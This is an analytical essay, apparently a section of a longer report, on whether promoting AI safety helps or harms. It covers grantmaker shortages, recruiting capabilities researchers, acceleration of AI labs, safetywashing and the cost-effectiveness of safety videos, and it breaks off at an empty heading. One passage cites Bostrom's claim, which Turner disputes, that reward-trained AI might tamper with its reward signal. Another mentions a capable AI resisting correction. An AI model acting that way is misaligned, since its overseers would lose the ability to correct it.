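Funding is a constraint partly because few people distribute it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide, who distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year and leave promising proposals unfunded because nobody has time to assess them. It also estimates that Coefficient Giving supplies well over half of the philanthropic money, so a project that Coefficient can't or won't support may have no other funder. Many in the field expect more donations from Anthropic's newly wealthy staff, but these would help less without more people to assess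 projects.

Opinions have differed on what recruits should work on. Carrick Flynn thought in 2017 that strategy research was the bottleneck. The organisations that MATS interviewed mostly want people who can quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda, but most of the technical ones expect people who can create new agendas to become more valuable within two years. A talk or video can't do much to teach that ability, though it might reach someone who already has it.

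### The wrong kind of recruit

Clay (2025) argues in *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers* that the field trains too many researchers and too few people for other roles. Of more than 20 full-time fellowships he knew of, only three were for non-researchers, and none of those accepted more than 2% of applicants. Someone who narrowly misses a research fellowship might have been outstanding in government or advocacy, but the available programmes steer people towards research. Graduates of the research programmes can show commitment to the cause more easily than outsiders, which helps them get management and policy jobs as well.

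Chris Clay cites a survey in which 25 leaders in effective altruism rated leadership, policy expertise and media engagement as the most valuable skills to recruit. Their priorities for that whole movement may differ from those for AI safety. Clay had also spent only about 30 hours on the question and had repeatedly failed to get into fellowships.

Later evidence mostly supports him. Two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimated that about 2,000 research fellows and 300 non-research fellows would train in 2026. The policy institute IAPS received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship but heard from only a few qualified people when it tried to hire someone to help run the programme. Governance organisations have noticed the gap too, and GovAI plans to adapt its programmes to careers outside research and policy.

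Some employers disagree about the remedy. One experienced hiring manager replied to Clay that he could teach a technical person to manage but could not teach a manager enough technical judgement to set priorities. That is a good reason to choose researchers to lead a research team, but a weak reason to choose them to run payroll or talk to journalists.

Who promotion reaches therefore matters more than how many people it reaches. Another thousand undergraduates who want to be researchers would mostly add to the number of people waiting for jobs or supervision, whereas a few dozen experienced engineers, managers or civil servants could employ or supervise those already waiting.

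### Recruiting the people who build AI

The most ambitious recruitment proposal, which dates from 2022, is to talk one-on-one with capabilities researchers, the people who make AI systems more powerful, and persuade as many as possible to switch to safety. Converts would then mentor further converts. Supporters also hoped to make safety research so prestigious that working on capabilities would become embarrassing, as working for an oil company is in some circles. They aimed to continue until most AI research was safety research or somebody had solved alignment.

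In theory, the field could spare the time for these conversations. Suppose there are 100,000 such researchers and engineers, and talking to each one takes five hours, including preparation. That is 500,000 hours, or roughly 280 people working for a year, about a quarter of the field by McAleese's count. If 1% switched to safety work, the field would gain 1,000 people and nearly double.

The 1% is a guess. Only 15% of the researchers who answered Vael Gates's follow-up reported doing anything new at work, which is a much smaller step than changing careers. Some prominent researchers have spent dozens of hours on the arguments and remain unconvinced, and most researchers would give up high pay and work they enjoy if they switched to safety. If 1,000 did switch, at $300,000 each, they would cost $300 million a year, about twice what Coefficient Giving's field-building team gave away in 2025.

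Absorbing them would be harder still. If a supervisor can take on three newcomers, 1,000 converts would need more than 330 supervisors, over half of the technical workforce in 2025. The field could lower its standards, but employers already struggle to judge candidates' quality. MATS's interviewees said that a three-month project is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Some suggested four-week work trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many candidates but produce less research.

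Supporters of the proposal have suggested a smaller version that avoids much of this by concentrating on the researchers, perhaps fewer than a thousand, who drive most of the progress in general AI. These researchers could run their own projects and supervise others, so even ten of them might ease the shortage of mentors.

Recruiting capabilities researchers into safety would do much more to expand safety work than to slow AI down. Moving 60 average researchers would enlarge a technical safety field of 600 by 10%, but would shrink a capabilities workforce of 100,000 by only 0.06%. Losing top researchers would hurt their companies more, but successors and rival companies would continue the work, so the stronger reason to recruit them is the safety work they would do.

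Some people trained by safety programmes could undo part of the gain by leaving for other work at AI companies, which can offer them millions of dollars. According to one rough count, about 30 fellowship alumni, or 4.5%, were working at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. That share is small, and some of them might have joined those companies anyway. But the count leaves out people on safety teams whose work also makes products more capable, as research on learning from human feedback has done. Whether the programmes slow AI development or speed it up could also depend on what a few exceptional alumni do, and the 4.5% figure doesn't measure their influence.

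The time left before AGI also affects who is worth recruiting. Toby Ord has argued that early growth in a movement multiplies the labour available later, but this only works if recruits have time to learn the work and teach others. One reader of Bergal's post, who expected extremely capable AI by 2028, guessed that half of those starting in the next year would never match AI systems as researchers. Someone replied that many recruits, including some university students, do useful work within a year. If both are roughly right, there is still time to recruit an engineer who can start next month, but perhaps not a 15-year-old who would take Hobbhahn's eight years.

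## Ways promotion can make things worse

The fifth premise of the argument for promotion is that the harms of promotion do not outweigh its gains. Critics raise at least five possible harms: promotion may speed up the technology it warns against, make the concern look foolish, distract people from harms AI already causes, provoke organised opposition, or produce a response that fails to address the danger.

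### Speeding up AI

Anyone warning that superhuman AI could destroy the world first has to convince people that someone can build it and that it would be enormously powerful. Some listeners will see a business opportunity, and others will decide to build it before someone they trust less does.

Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that this has already happened. DeepMind's first investor, Peter Thiel, donated to Eliezer Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Jaan Tallinn, another important donor to safety work, also invested early. In 2015 Elon Musk and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference, and months later they helped found OpenAI. According to Alton, in *The end is nigh*, Sam Altman has called Yudkowsky "critical in the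 decision" to start OpenAI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, citing safety as a reason.

Private emails show how concern about AI could become a reason to build it. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages released through a lawsuit and by OpenAI itself. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month before OpenAI's launch, an email that OpenAI later published shows Altman planning to require the board's consent before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity. By February 2016 Musk was writing that DeepMind, which Google had bought, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news. Altman and Musk had apparently accepted much of the safety argument and concluded that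 they should compete.

Some people in the safety field regret its part in founding AI companies. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts, conducted for the research organisation FAR AI between March 2023 and February 2024. Five of the experts thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed. One of them, Daniel Filan, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong. Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, because ChatGPT made policymakers pay attention.

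The main defence is that these companies, or others like them, would have appeared anyway. Google and Facebook were already competing for AI researchers when OpenAI began. Facebook offered one researcher about $1.25 million a year, according to one of the emails. The technical advances didn't depend on safety advocates either. Academics in Toronto built AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that drew much of the industry into neural networks, and Google researchers published the design behind modern language models in 2017.

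This defence is weaker for DeepMind. According to a *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, a history of the company, Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else believed in the idea. By late 2012 he had stopped because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. If other investors would have come in once the idea was mainstream, his early money may have given DeepMind a head start of about two years. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told Bloomberg that AGI was still far from mainstream in 2014 and that people were afraid to talk to him about it. A founder has some reason to remember his idea as unpopular, but the remark suggests that while plenty of companies wanted better AI, few were openly aiming for AGI.

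Two kinds of evidence could help settle how much difference safety advocates made. One is what the founders wrote, and whom they asked for money, before they met any advocates. If DeepMind had other willing investors in 2010, Thiel's introduction mattered little. The other is what laboratories with fewer ties to the safety movement were doing before OpenAI demonstrated what large language models could do. If they were already building such models, OpenAI may have brought the technology forward by only a few months. If they started only after seeing OpenAI's results, the difference could be years.

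Even if researchers knew how much promotion had accelerated AGI, they would still need to estimate how much that acceleration adds to the risk. Suppose each additional year of safety research before AGI lowers the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point, and promotion has brought AGI forward by 18 months. Promotion must then reduce the risk by 0.75 percentage points in other ways to offset the lost time. The lost months are the last ones before AGI, when the safety field is at its largest, so they would probably have produced far more research than the same number of months in 2017.

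Landau-Taylor doesn't accept that AGI would be safer if it arrived later. He thinks American institutions are getting worse at handling complex problems, so a delay of five or ten years could leave them less prepared. (He also sees no good reason to expect AGI soon.) But most people who want to buy time want it for technical research, which accumulates even if governments decline. On that view, acceleration is a real harm, and Landau-Taylor's history of the companies is a stronger argument against promotion than his own case requires.

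This looked risky at the time, too. Landau-Taylor recalls asking two leaders of the movement in 2013, one of them the head of MIRI, whether raising awareness might inspire people to build AGI faster. He says both thought it might, and neither explained why the benefits would outweigh that risk. This is one critic's memory of private conversations, but it is consistent with the early proposals, which didn't weigh the benefits against that risk either.

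He predicts that the same thing will happen with governments. If campaigners persuade Washington that AI is the key to the future, he expects it to fund AI research for military purposes, as it has with other powerful technologies. By early December 2026, the federal government's main response was a voluntary accord with AI companies, not the halt that campaigners want or the military programme that he fears. In Britain, Andy Burnham's worries about AI led him to ask for an international agreement. But he is only one leader, and a government that has failed to get an agreement might still choose to race.

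New campaigns aimed at investors probably pose less risk of speeding up AI development than such campaigns did in 2010, because investors in 2026 have already heard that AI may be powerful.

### Bad arguments and altered ones

When Luke Muehlhauser proposed promoting safety to AGI researchers in 2012, a reader warned that his institute's involvement would make people associate AI safety with cranks. Poor arguments can have the same effect, and someone who has dismissed one may not listen to a better argument later.

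A speaker on the podcast episode *The Scouts* recalls that before 2015 the people building AI and those worried about it mostly didn't talk, and each group thought the other crazy or reckless. Some researchers feared that complaints about AI risk would hurt their funding. A 2015 conference brought the two sides together, which may have helped. It also introduced some of OpenAI's future founders to one another's concerns. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called Elon Musk's fears "hysterical", according to a journalist's message in the email archive.

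Nine of the 17 people McLean interviewed thought their own field had relied too much on long theoretical arguments, especially those of Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. Alex Turner, for instance, objected to Bostrom's claim in *Superintelligence* that training an AI with rewards teaches it to pursue the reward signal itself, which would lead it to tamper with the signal. Turner said this might be true of some systems but was not inherent to the method. A machine-learning researcher who notices one overstated step like this may reasonably trust the rest of the argument less. Evan Hubinger defended the older theoretical work, saying that no highly capable general models existed to experiment on at the time.

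They disagreed about tone. Four thought some advocates put people off with extreme or strange views, and two complained about jargon such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. David Krueger thought that the field was too timid and that phrases like "AI might take over" were a good way to get attention.

If promotion has damaged the concern's reputation, something else has outweighed the damage. AI researchers' support for safety research grew considerably between 2016 and 2023, and more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed the July 2026 letter on pacing development. But average support can rise even if promotion permanently puts some people off. A campaigner could learn more by randomly giving researchers either a cautious or an alarming version of the argument, then checking months later whether they were willing to read more on the subject.

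Promoters can also do harm by making the argument too agreeable. One critic within the safety community complains that people trying to reach machine-learning researchers have reshaped the arguments to fit an ordinary machine-learning paper. Some readers then conclude that safety means teaching AI systems moral philosophy, or that OpenAI had already aligned its language models by training them on human feedback. They support "AI safety" without understanding what worried the people who persuaded them. Promoters have an incentive to reshape the arguments this way because, as Vael Gates and Collin Burns found, researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field.

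Adam Gleave, another of McLean's interviewees, sees less of a conflict. He said that if you want to align a language model, stopping it from saying toxic things is a great test. Working on a familiar problem can prepare a researcher for the unfamiliar one, provided the researcher knows that it is only a first step. An easy way to check whether the adapted material still conveys the original argument would be to ask researchers who have read it to explain why a very capable AI might resist correction. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar when it checked that skeptics and concerned participants could state each other's views. Nobody seems to have done this with outreach to researchers, so the testimony about distortion is plausible, but there is no measure of how common distortion is.

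### Distraction from present harms

A 2023 *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes it and asks why people shouldn't care about both. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords has also said exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyber attacks and disinformation.

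AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates the social effects of automated systems, argues in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) that anyone who ranks risks by expected value will find it difficult to care about both extinction and present harms. On that reasoning, even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by all the generations who might otherwise live, outweighs any harm to people alive today. AlgorithmWatch says this moves attention and money away from discrimination, environmental damage and corporate accountability. To show the resources involved, it cites $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. It also points to a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy that placed a staff member in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI policy.

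The best test so far concerns ordinary people. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI. A control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between the groups that read them.

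The existential headlines did raise concern about existential risk. Ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows how the existential headlines changed those ratings compared with the control group:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
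|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely they are | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely they are | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How big their impact would be | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How big their impact would be | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

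A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would probably fall below the usual 5% threshold by luck if the headlines had no effect.

Only the 0.42-point fall in the second study suggests distraction, but it narrowly missed the threshold, and the third study didn't reproduce it. The third study is more reliable on this point because it had more participants and each person rated every statement about immediate harms instead of one chosen at random. People generally remained more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

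Hoes and Gilardi asked for ratings, and a person can rate every harm as serious, but a foundation has limited money and a committee has limited time for hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Reading five headlines is also much less exposure than several years of news coverage.

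AlgorithmWatch's examples don't settle the institutional question either, because they show where money and access went but not what they displaced. If Open Philanthropy would otherwise have spent the $336 million on malaria, research on algorithmic bias lost nothing. Similarly, suppose a committee holds four hearings a year on AI, all about present harms, and after a campaign it holds twelve, half of them about extinction. The share of hearings about present harms falls from all to half, but the number rises from four to six. To test for distraction, researchers would have to measure both the share and the number, and compare legislatures that campaigners had briefed with similar ones they had not.

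*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes another version of the charge, that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, and that the hype draws attention away from present harms. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then made people worry more about extinction. That is plausible for 2023 but doesn't explain the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI, which came years before ChatGPT.

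The two groups could work together more than they do. Two of McLean's interviewees thought safety researchers had been too quick to dismiss people who work on bias and concentrated power. Gleave noted that both groups want more testing and independent audits. McLean's report compares them to environmentalists, some of whom care most about birds and others about sea levels.

Distraction from present harms matters to the people harmed, but it raises existential risk only indirectly. For example, Loi and colleagues propose that neglected rights violations could weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against larger threats. They acknowledge that their claim about neglected risks needs empirical research.

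### Parties and political money

Promoting AI safety can attract well-funded opponents when it threatens profits. In August 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees, with more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network favours one set of national rules over separate state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act. He lost his primary in 2026. NDTV Profit put total spending on the midterm fight over AI at $110 million.

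This is unusually direct evidence of a backlash, because the network singled out Bores for his work on AI. Singling him out may also have discouraged other legislators from writing a similar bill. But the industry would have had reason to oppose binding rules whatever inspired them, and it had already fought California's SB 1047 in 2024. Any campaign that wins costly restrictions on AI companies will almost certainly annoy them. Some of the industry's money also supports the other side, including the $20 million Anthropic gave in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

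Polarisation could do more damage than advertising because it is hard to reverse, even with a lot of money. Suppose the electorate divides evenly between two parties, and 70% of voters support a safety law. If support is 75% in one party and 65% in the other, legislators in both have a reason to vote for the law. If it is 100% and 40%, national support is still 70%, but most voters in the second party don't support it. A binding federal law will usually need 60 votes in the Senate, so the second pattern could be enough to stop it.

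Americans hadn't split along party lines over AI by 2025, when about half of both Republicans and Democrats told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Later signs are mixed. Warnings from AI executives persuaded liberals but not conservatives in Engagious's message tests, yet the new House caucus on AI safety has members from both parties. Republicans could still come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, since Donald Trump opposes slowing AI down and Democrats benefited from voters' anger about data centres.

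Safety promotion may not have caused the partisan gap, since a president's statements and a fight over electricity bills could have produced it on their own. Promoters can still make it worse by attaching the issue to one party's other causes. Ben Cottier told McLean that poor-quality online argument was already contributing to polarisation, and that nothing gets done once an issue is polarised. He advised showing some empathy to opponents, such as people who want AI models to be freely available, and looking for compromises with them.

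### Safety in name only

Once customers, staff and governments want safe AI, a company gains by appearing safe, whether or not it is. Critics call this safetywashing. OpenAI's early emails show how a noble purpose can help a company grow. Musk wrote that the whole point of its launch announcement was to attract top talent. As DeepMind prepared counteroffers, Altman reported that team members were saying DeepMind unfortunately did not have "do the right thing" on its side. The founders may well have been sincere, but their mission still helped them hire researchers to build more powerful AI.

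Loi and colleagues think existential risk is an especially convenient concern for a company to express. It costs the company nothing if AI stays under control, and if humanity goes extinct, profits will no longer matter. By contrast, a rule against biased hiring software would affect this year's sales. Their argument applies much better to vague statements about extinction than to demands to stop training larger models, which would cost the companies a great deal.

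Promises can also be weaker than they look. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that the new laboratory would "aggressively support all regulation", but nine years later OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Anthropic withdrew its 2023 promise to pause when it might have lost its position by keeping it. Neither case proves that the company was insincere at the start, but both suggest judging a company's commitment only by what it has given up. Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model would count if outsiders could verify the original schedule.

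Researchers who would normally criticise the companies may be badly placed to do so. Three of McLean's interviewees thought the safety community was too close to the leading companies, where many of its members work. These employees may want their own company to win, and their contracts limit what they can say, in some cases for life.

Real rules can also make things worse. Cottier said that regulation might slow careful countries while reckless ones carried on, and the same could happen with companies. Suppose a careful company is three months ahead of a careless one, and a rule that only the careful company follows delays it by four months. The careless company now reaches AGI a month earlier than the careful one, and people have to live with its system. Voluntary agreements are the most prone to this problem because the companies that sign them are likely to be the more careful ones. A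 law that covers every large developer in a country avoids much of the problem among domestic companies, but it doesn't stop foreign companies from getting ahead.

Three of the interviewees opposed campaigning for a pause, and one supported it. Nora Belrose, one of the opponents, has argued that a pause would leave safety researchers testing their ideas on weak models, drive other research to places with looser rules, and make progress more sudden when the pause ended. Her first point was stronger in 2023, because researchers now have highly capable models to study. Her other two points depend on how many countries join and how a pause ends, which is why campaigners such as MIRI ask for a treaty.

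Most of the evidence for misdirected responses therefore concerns companies that said one thing and later did another. It is much harder to show that promoting AI safety left anyone worse off than silence would have. Without public concern, Anthropic might have had no promise to withdraw, and California and New York might have had no disclosure laws. Safetywashing does harm if it satisfies people who would otherwise have demanded something better.

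### Which harms have the best evidence

Acceleration has the strongest evidence of the five harms. Independent accounts agree on the links between safety advocates and the founders, and the founders' emails show that their concern about AI became a plan to build it. The size of the effect is uncertain, but even a modest effect could outweigh many small gains. Organised opposition has the next strongest evidence, since opponents openly spent money against the author of a safety law. The evidence that promotion has polarised voters is much weaker.

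Misdirected responses rank third because the broken promises are on record, but the claim that rules favour careless companies rests mainly on reasoning. Discredit and distortion rank fourth because several insiders believe they happen, but researchers' growing support for safety work is evidence against any large loss of reputation. Distraction has the weakest support. Experiments on individuals found no consistent sign of it, and nobody has properly tested for it in institutions.

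McLean's interviews are only a rough check on this order. He spoke to 17 people, all of whom took existential risk seriously and none of whom were from MIRI, and he finished before the political spending of 2025 and 2026 began. Three thought the field had erred by doing too little, having underestimated for years what public support and government policy could achieve.

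## Promotion compared with other uses of the same money

Premise 6 is that a donor's next dollar does more when spent on promotion than on direct work. The comparison matters because a dollar spent on a video can't also pay a researcher.

### Why the next dollar matters

The average result of past spending can be a poor guide to what more spending would do. Suppose a video channel's first $100,000 produced 20 million minutes of viewing, and its second $100,000, which mostly reached the same subscribers, produced 5 million. The channel has averaged 125 minutes per dollar, but the second $100,000 produced only 50 minutes per dollar. Another channel that has consistently produced 100 minutes per dollar is a better place for the next dollar, despite its lower average.

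Returns usually diminish like this because people take the best opportunities first. Neglected work is attractive because its best opportunities may still be available. But donors may have neglected it because they looked and found little worth funding. The best use of someone's next hour can also differ from the best use of their next dollar. For example, a good machine-learning engineer may do more by working on safety research while giving money to a campaign.

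Donors also have to ask what would have happened without their money. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, imagine a researcher whose question ten other teams are also studying. A grant to her may achieve little, because one of the other teams would probably have found the answer anyway. Similarly, a fifth video about a scenario that four channels have already covered may change few minds, especially if the same people subscribe to all five channels.

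A gift can also change what other donors do. Suppose Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, would have covered a research group's whole budget. A $10,000 gift to that group frees $10,000 for whatever Coefficient would fund next. If Coefficient would never have supported a campaign group, a gift to that group adds the full $10,000 to promotion. Small donors may therefore have more reason than Coefficient to fund promotion, even if they otherwise agree with it.

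### How the money divides

Nobody seems to publish a reliable split of AI safety funding between promotion, policy work and technical research. The totals by funder are much better known. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from a platform where donors fund public project proposals, gives these figures, many of them best guesses:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
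| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35m | $64m |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32m | about $138m |

The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, roughly three times the 2025 total, though some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

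Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports one combined figure for technical safety, security and field-building, which rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. Coefficient's field-building grants can pay for media as well as training, so the figure probably includes some promotion.

Other sources don't fill the gap. *Announcing Trace* describes a Manifund database of $2.8 billion in grants since 2003, searchable by cause, but Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and some may be wrong. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts 86% of that fund's $34 million under AI and 7% under biosecurity, but doesn't separate campaigns from laboratory work. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, technical safety accounts for about 60% of the field's recorded events in 2024–2026, and foundations and strategy for 6%, down from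 67% in 2005–2013. Events vary in cost, though, so 60% of events could be a much larger or smaller share of the money.

In 2026 Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will do alignment research. That is at least 18 times what all the AI safety video channels in the study below had spent by September 2025. Rational Animations, the most expensive of them, had spent about $4.4 million, more than the others combined, so the total was less than $8.8 million. Promotion also includes books, campaigns and briefings for legislators, so this rough comparison doesn't show promotion's share of funding, but video at least looks neglected.

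The shortage of grantmakers also affects how much good an extra dollar does. Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on what it can do. The platform announced in *We're building grantmaking.ai* ran a $1 million round and received 581 applications, according to Manifund. Reviewers endorsed 91 projects and the money covered 33, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from the round. An extra $30,000 from a donor who can judge small projects may therefore do more good than the same amount given to a large fund that is short of staff.

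### The price of a minute of video

Marcus Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (September 2025), tried to measure what donors get for money spent on videos. He worked with Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, whose platform had funded some AI safety videos and was considering funding more. They counted:

**quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × quality of audience × fidelity of message × alignment of message**

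Quality of audience is 1 for a random person in the world, and higher for people who have more influence or are at a turning point in their careers. Fidelity is how well a minute of the video conveys the intended message, compared with an average minute by Robert Miles, who has made videos about AI safety for about ten years. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and depends on what the evaluator wants viewers to hear. An evaluator who most wants videos to encourage viewers to change careers, and thinks a call to pause AI is half as good, would give 0.5 to a video calling for a pause.

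Abramovitch asked creators for their own figures. Where he got none, he collected view counts automatically and assumed that people watched 33% of each video. He included the creators' unpaid time as a cost and subtracted what they earned from advertising and sponsors. One commenter later used the study's data to work out plain views per dollar:

| Channel | Cost in the study | Views per dollar |
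|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips | $24,000 | 217 |
| AI in Context | $126,000 for one video | 36 |
| AI Species | $200,000 | 35 |
| Cognitive Revolution | $750,000, less $500,000 in revenue | 23 |
| Robert Miles | $1 million | 7 |
| Rational Animations | $4.4 million | 5 |

Abramovitch's own ranking was quite different. AI Species and Cognitive Revolution, which earn money from their videos, ranked highest, along with well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Short clips and long podcasts did worse, and Rational Animations came eighth. He estimated that good channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar. Without adjusting for quality, paying people the average world income to watch would buy about 10 minutes per dollar, and YouTube or Super Bowl advertising would buy about 8.

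This comparison favours the channels because their minutes are adjusted and advertising's are not. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a weight of 12. A channel with that weight, and 1 for the other two factors, would need only 12.5 unadjusted minutes to score 150, which is barely more than advertising buys. Its audience may well deserve the extra weight, but most of the channel's advantage would then depend on a judgement about who is watching.

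Some of the inputs were also wrong or disputed. Trazzi said the study had underestimated his viewing time about tenfold and that he had spent $8,000. His numbers raised his TikTok figure from 18 minutes per dollar to 389. Abramovitch insisted on counting the weeks Trazzi had worked unpaid, for a total of $26,000, which would lower the figure to about 160. Miles said the study had overstated his funding and left out the videos he made for another channel, and had therefore underestimated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include unpaid time. Corrections this large could easily change the ranking.

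The weights are just as uncertain. Miles got his high audience score partly because everyone named him first when Abramovitch asked roughly 50 people to name AI safety creators. Abramovitch had met about 46 of them at a San Francisco venue and a regular social event. Trazzi gave his own YouTube channel a combined weight of 2.7, while Abramovitch had given it 0.2. Abramovitch encouraged people to enter their own weights and said his results shouldn't cause large shifts in funding.

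Critics also doubted that the hundredth minute a person watches is worth as much as the first. One critic would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction (200 million minutes in total) than 4 million watch an hour (240 million minutes). Abramovitch said he would be pretty sure he preferred the hour only if 5 or 6 million people watched it, or 300 to 360 million minutes. So he also values later minutes somewhat less, although his formula doesn't include that discount.

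The most serious objection is that viewing time, like a view count, doesn't measure persuasion or action. A few viewers may also matter more than millions of minutes watched by others. Three people told Abramovitch that they work in AI safety because of Miles's videos. If they do valuable research, it could account for most of the good done by donations to Miles, even though these three people add almost nothing to his total viewing time.

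### From watching to acting

*Writing Doom*, a 2024 short film about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd, shows how much the metric leaves out. A reader of the study calculated that the film had 507,000 views and was 27 minutes long. If people watched a third of it on average, that makes 507,000 × 27 × ⅓, or about 4.56 million viewer minutes. The film won a $20,000 prize, and if that was also its cost, each dollar bought 228 minutes. (The true cost could be higher or lower, because Shepherd's budget may have been under $20,000 but her time was worth something too.)

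The next step is to ask how many viewers the film persuaded and how many of those acted. The rates in this table are invented, and it treats each view as a different person. It gives the cost per person who acts:

| | 1 in 1,000 of those persuaded act | 1 in 10,000 act |
|---|---|---|
| 1% lastingly persuaded | $3,900 | $39,000 |
| 0.1% lastingly persuaded | $39,000 | $390,000 |

In the first case, the film persuades 5,070 people and about five of them act. In the last, it persuades 507, and the donor would need to fund about 20 such films to expect one person to act. Viewer minutes are the same in both cases, but the cost per person who acts differs by a factor of 100.

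Nobody has measured either rate for this film, and evidence from elsewhere doesn't narrow them down much. The Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about AI risk, surveyed people who had seen its media work and reported that 22% on average had lastingly changed their minds. If the same share of the film's viewers did so, and 1 in 1,000 of those acted, the film would cost only about $180 per person who acted. But people surveyed about an article may read it more attentively than people who click on a film watch it. The Harvard survey had no later follow-up, so it doesn't show how many people lastingly changed their minds.

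Rates of action vary even more. In 2025 the small YouTube channel Siliconversations devoted a whole video to asking viewers to email their representatives. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40. A collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations reportedly led to far fewer emails from 1.4 million views. The request in the video probably mattered more than the size of the audience. But emailing a politician is much easier than changing careers, and if the emails had won over politicians at the same rate as ControlAI's British emails, 2,000 would have won over at most two.

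### Paying for researchers instead

Field-building is a useful comparison because, like a successful film, it can lead another person to work on safety. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety modelled several programmes for students and professional researchers. It measured their results in quality-adjusted research years, each equal to a year's work by a research scientist of average ability on a relevant topic. It adjusted for each person's ability, the relevance of their topic, their productivity at that stage of their career and the chance that they would leave the field. It also gave less weight to research further in the future, and compared the research people did after a programme with what they would have done without it.

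This is a better measure than viewer minutes because it counts work that people do, but it still depends on the rates that are hardest to observe. Suppose a $50,000 workshop attracts 100 people, and 2% of them each do five extra years of safety research because of it. That makes ten extra years, which count as five after halving for relevance, so each adjusted year costs $10,000. If only 0.2% do so, each adjusted year costs $100,000. The models date from when the field was smaller, and an extra graduate may add less now that many organisations lack people to supervise juniors.

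According to newer figures from Manifund, BlueDot Impact offers grants, generally starting at $20,000, to people switching to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. A donor could therefore directly help one person change careers for about what *Writing Doom* might have cost. If one recipient in four does useful work they wouldn't otherwise have done, each additional person costs $80,000, and the film is cheaper in three of the four cases in the table above. But that comparison holds only if the viewers who act also take up safety work, since $3,900 would be a very high price for a viewer who only sends one email.

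A fair comparison would also subtract the harm that direct work can do. Open Philanthropy once gave OpenAI $30 million. According to Campos and Schiff, critics say this grant helped speed up AI, while others reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant bought some influence over safety. They also report that Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation in the AI safety community, closed one of its core programmes because of serious doubts about whether it had helped or hurt.

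### Two views of where the money should go

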